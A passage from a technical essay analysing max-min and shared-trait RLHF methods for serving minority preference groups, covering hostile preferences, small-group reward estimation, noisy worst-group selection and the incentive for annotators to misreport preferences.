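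The problem is more serious when a group's preferences are hostile. Suppose 1% of people are content only when the model disparages a religious minority. The average objective gives them 1% of the weight, but max-min could give them most of it, because every decent answer leaves them the least satisfied. The religious minority's low reward from disparaging answers gives it some protection, since max-min will not push its reward below the hostile group's. But max-min would still trade the minority's dignity for the hostile group's satisfaction until the two groups were equally satisfied.

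Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy and malice from the preferences that society should count. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it cannot require anyone to help satisfy ill will. A developer can apply a similar filter by ruling out certain responses before training or leaving some comparisons out of the data. Comparisons are hard to filter because a choice between two responses does not show the person's motive. Someone who rejects an answer about immigration may object to its politics, its length or a factual mistake.

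Some choices may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is put, to responses with no preference behind them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines cases where people must choose between two responses even though they prefer neither. An even split could then mean either that two groups hold firm, opposing preferences or that most people are indifferent. The paper proves that forced choices alone cannot support decisions that depend on which of these is true, and it analyses data in which people may also decline to choose. It does not claim that every lasting disagreement deserves moral weight.

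Under max-min, one group with no preferences can prevent any improvement for the others. Suppose the developer measures each group's gain over the reference policy, and one cluster consists of people who answered at random. An accurate reward model gives every response the same reward for that cluster, so its gain is always zero. No policy can then raise the lowest gain above zero, and the KL penalty makes the unchanged reference policy the best choice.

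The developer currently decides how to divide people into groups, and which group sizes and preferences count. Discrimination law provides a ready-made list of protected characteristics, but it leaves out many groups that share a minority taste or opinion. A public panel would have more legitimacy, though its members would disagree too. A developer can at least publish its list of groups and test whether other reasonable lists would change the policy much.

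### Learning a small group's reward

Each group then needs an accurate reward model. In MaxMin-RLHF, each group's model learns only from that group's choices. For rewards that are linear in known features, the error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$. A group that supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons has 100, so its bound is ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. This helps explain the 20% threshold that Mukherjee and colleagues found when they repeated the film-review experiment.

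In SharedRep-RLHF, their own method, groups share a few traits and differ only in how they weight them. The reward for group $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^{\top}B\,w_u .$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response, and $B$ is a matrix that turns them into scores for $K$ traits. The group's weights on those traits, $w_u$, are non-negative and sum to one. Everyone's comparisons help fit $B$. With 768 features and two traits, each group therefore has only one free weight of its own to estimate, instead of 768.

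Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error for every group then falls with the total number of comparisons, $N$, instead of $N_u$. This claim is too strong because, although everybody's data can be used to estimate the traits, a group's weights on them can be estimated only from its own choices. If a group made one comparison, its weights would remain almost unknown however many comparisons the others made. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats the error as the same for all groups. A bound with one term for the shared traits and another for the group's own weights would be more plausible, and would still favour sharing when $K$ is small.

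Their estimate of how many comparisons are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best max-min value is the larger of two numbers. One grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in ordinary RLHF. The other is the fourth-power term mentioned earlier, for identifying the worst-off group, which in full grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal Y|+2}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)^{4},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that describe the data. Here $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible responses and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap in entropy between the worst-off group's ideal policy and another group's.

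The result assumes linear, bounded rewards and known group membership, and it relies on the faulty entropy lemma discussed earlier. Even where the lemma holds, the exact formula multiplies the data requirement by about 5,500 if $\Delta_{\min}$ is half of $\log|\mathcal Y|+2$, and by about 66 million if it is a tenth. Far fewer comparisons may be enough in practice, but a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many.

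### Three tests of shared traits

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method with simulated groups on three tasks.

- **Film reviews.** A GPT-2 model continued reviews. The majority wanted short text, and the minority put 70% of its weight on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity.
- **School mathematics.** A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved word problems. Both groups put 20% of their weight on correct answers. The majority put the rest on brevity, and the minority put it on detailed, step-by-step explanation.
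- **Dialogue.** A TinyLlama model with 1.1 billion parameters answered users, who had the preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness described earlier.

Each cell below gives the minority's mean score, then the majority's. The last column comes from max-min training with the true rewards, so it shows what perfect reward models would achieve.

| Task and minority share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF | True rewards |
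|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.590, 0.445 | 0.687, 0.693 | 0.808, 0.848 |
| Film reviews, 20% | 0.673, 0.523 | 0.725, 0.750 | 0.808, 0.848 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.239, 0.405 | 0.310, 0.598 | 0.415, 0.784 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 0.194, 0.574 | 0.293, 0.587 | 0.415, 0.784 |
| Mathematics, 20% | 0.296, 0.522 | 0.270, 0.599 | 0.415, 0.784 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.038, −0.119 | 0.017, −0.329 | 0.032, 0.442 |

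Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's score, but the max-min objective concerns whichever group scores lowest. On film reviews, the majority scores lowest under MaxMin-RLHF, even when it supplies 99% of the data. Sharing traits improves the lowest score more than it improves the minority's. When the minority supplies 1% of the data, it raises the lowest score from 0.445 to 0.687.

In mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF does better than MaxMin-RLHF for the minority at shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, but worse at 15% and 20%. This fits the theory, since sharing helps most when a group has little data of its own and can hurt when it has more. But the results are noisy. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority scored 0.239 at a 1% share and only 0.137 at 5%, although the larger share provided more data. The reported margins of error are about 0.003, so they probably leave out differences between training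 runs.

In the dialogue experiment, by contrast, SharedRep-RLHF made the worst-off group worse off, by the scores Mukherjee and colleagues use. The majority has the lower reward here, and its score fell from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues count the result as a success because the minority's score rose from −0.038 to 0.017.

### Choosing the wrong group as the worst off

Errors in the reward models also affect which group the algorithm helps. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. If ten groups all have a true reward of 0.5 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate averages about 0.35. The algorithm would then treat one group as badly served even though all ten are served equally well.

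Small groups have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to look worst off by accident. Suppose a large group's true reward is 0.50, estimated with a standard error of 0.02, and a small group's is 0.60, estimated with a standard error of 0.20. The small group appears worse off 31% of the time. With nine such small groups, at least one appears worse off than the large group about 96% of the time.

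Some of this noise averages out, because the algorithm scores new responses in every round of training. But mistakes in the reward model persist. The algorithm focuses too much on a group if that group's reward model scores everything too low, and too little if it scores everything too high.

Reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimated reward as a precaution. If the margin is larger for small groups, they look worse off and the algorithm picks them more often. SharedRep-RLHF subtracts the same margin from every group, which leaves their order unchanged. Statisticians often pull noisy estimates towards the overall average instead, which reduces false alarms but can hide a small group that is badly served. The most reliable remedy is more data. Max-min training ignores group sizes, so a developer can recruit enough people from a group that makes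 up 1% of users to supply 10% of the comparisons.

### The incentive to look dissatisfied

People may gain by misreporting which responses they prefer, as well as by understating their satisfaction in ratings. A method is strategyproof if honest answers are always a person's best choice, whatever everyone else does. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

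The paper's example has two people and two features, which could be detail and warmth. Ann's reward is the amount of detail, and Ben's is the average of detail and warmth. Response P scores 0.5 on both features, and response Q scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. P gives each person 0.5, while Q gives Ann 0.75 and Ben 0.375, so max-min selects P if both report their preferences honestly. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her reported reward for P is 0, and max-min selects Q. Her true reward then rises to 0.75, and Ben's falls to 0.375.

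If the policy may mix the two responses, it gives Q 57% of the time, and Ann still gains, with a true reward of 0.64. She lies only when choosing between responses, so a developer cannot prevent the lie by not collecting satisfaction ratings.

Average training has the same weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one dishonest person can make a method that maximises average reward almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. They also prove that with $k$ people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the highest possible average reward. This limit comes from a theorem in voting theory that with three or more options, a strategyproof rule must follow one person's choice, pick between two fixed options, or choose at random among rules of these kinds. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite worth 1 to them and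 nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth almost 1 to each of them. Following any one person's choice gives a total reward of 1, while the shared second choice gives nearly 10.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also study strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by lying. Their main example is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. In the case with the hard-to-please 1%, this rule would give the third group a reward of only 0.101.

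Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each person's weight on every feature, takes the median weight across people, and maximises a cautious estimate of the resulting reward to allow for uncertainty. People gain little by exaggerating, because making an extreme weight more extreme does not move the median. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the features well and a policy can vary each feature independently.

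The median resists exaggeration by ignoring how extreme anyone's preferences are, which conflicts with the purpose of max-min. In a population split 80 to 20, the median weight on every feature is the majority's, so the minority has no influence.

One person who misreports their preferences barely changes a reward model fitted to thousands of people's choices, but fewer people need to coordinate to shift a small group's model. When groups are found by clustering, people who agree to answer in an unusual way may also form a cluster of their own. Max-min protects a cluster of 1% as much as one of 80%, so a small faction could gain far more influence by looking like a separate, dissatisfied group than by answering honestly as part of a larger one.
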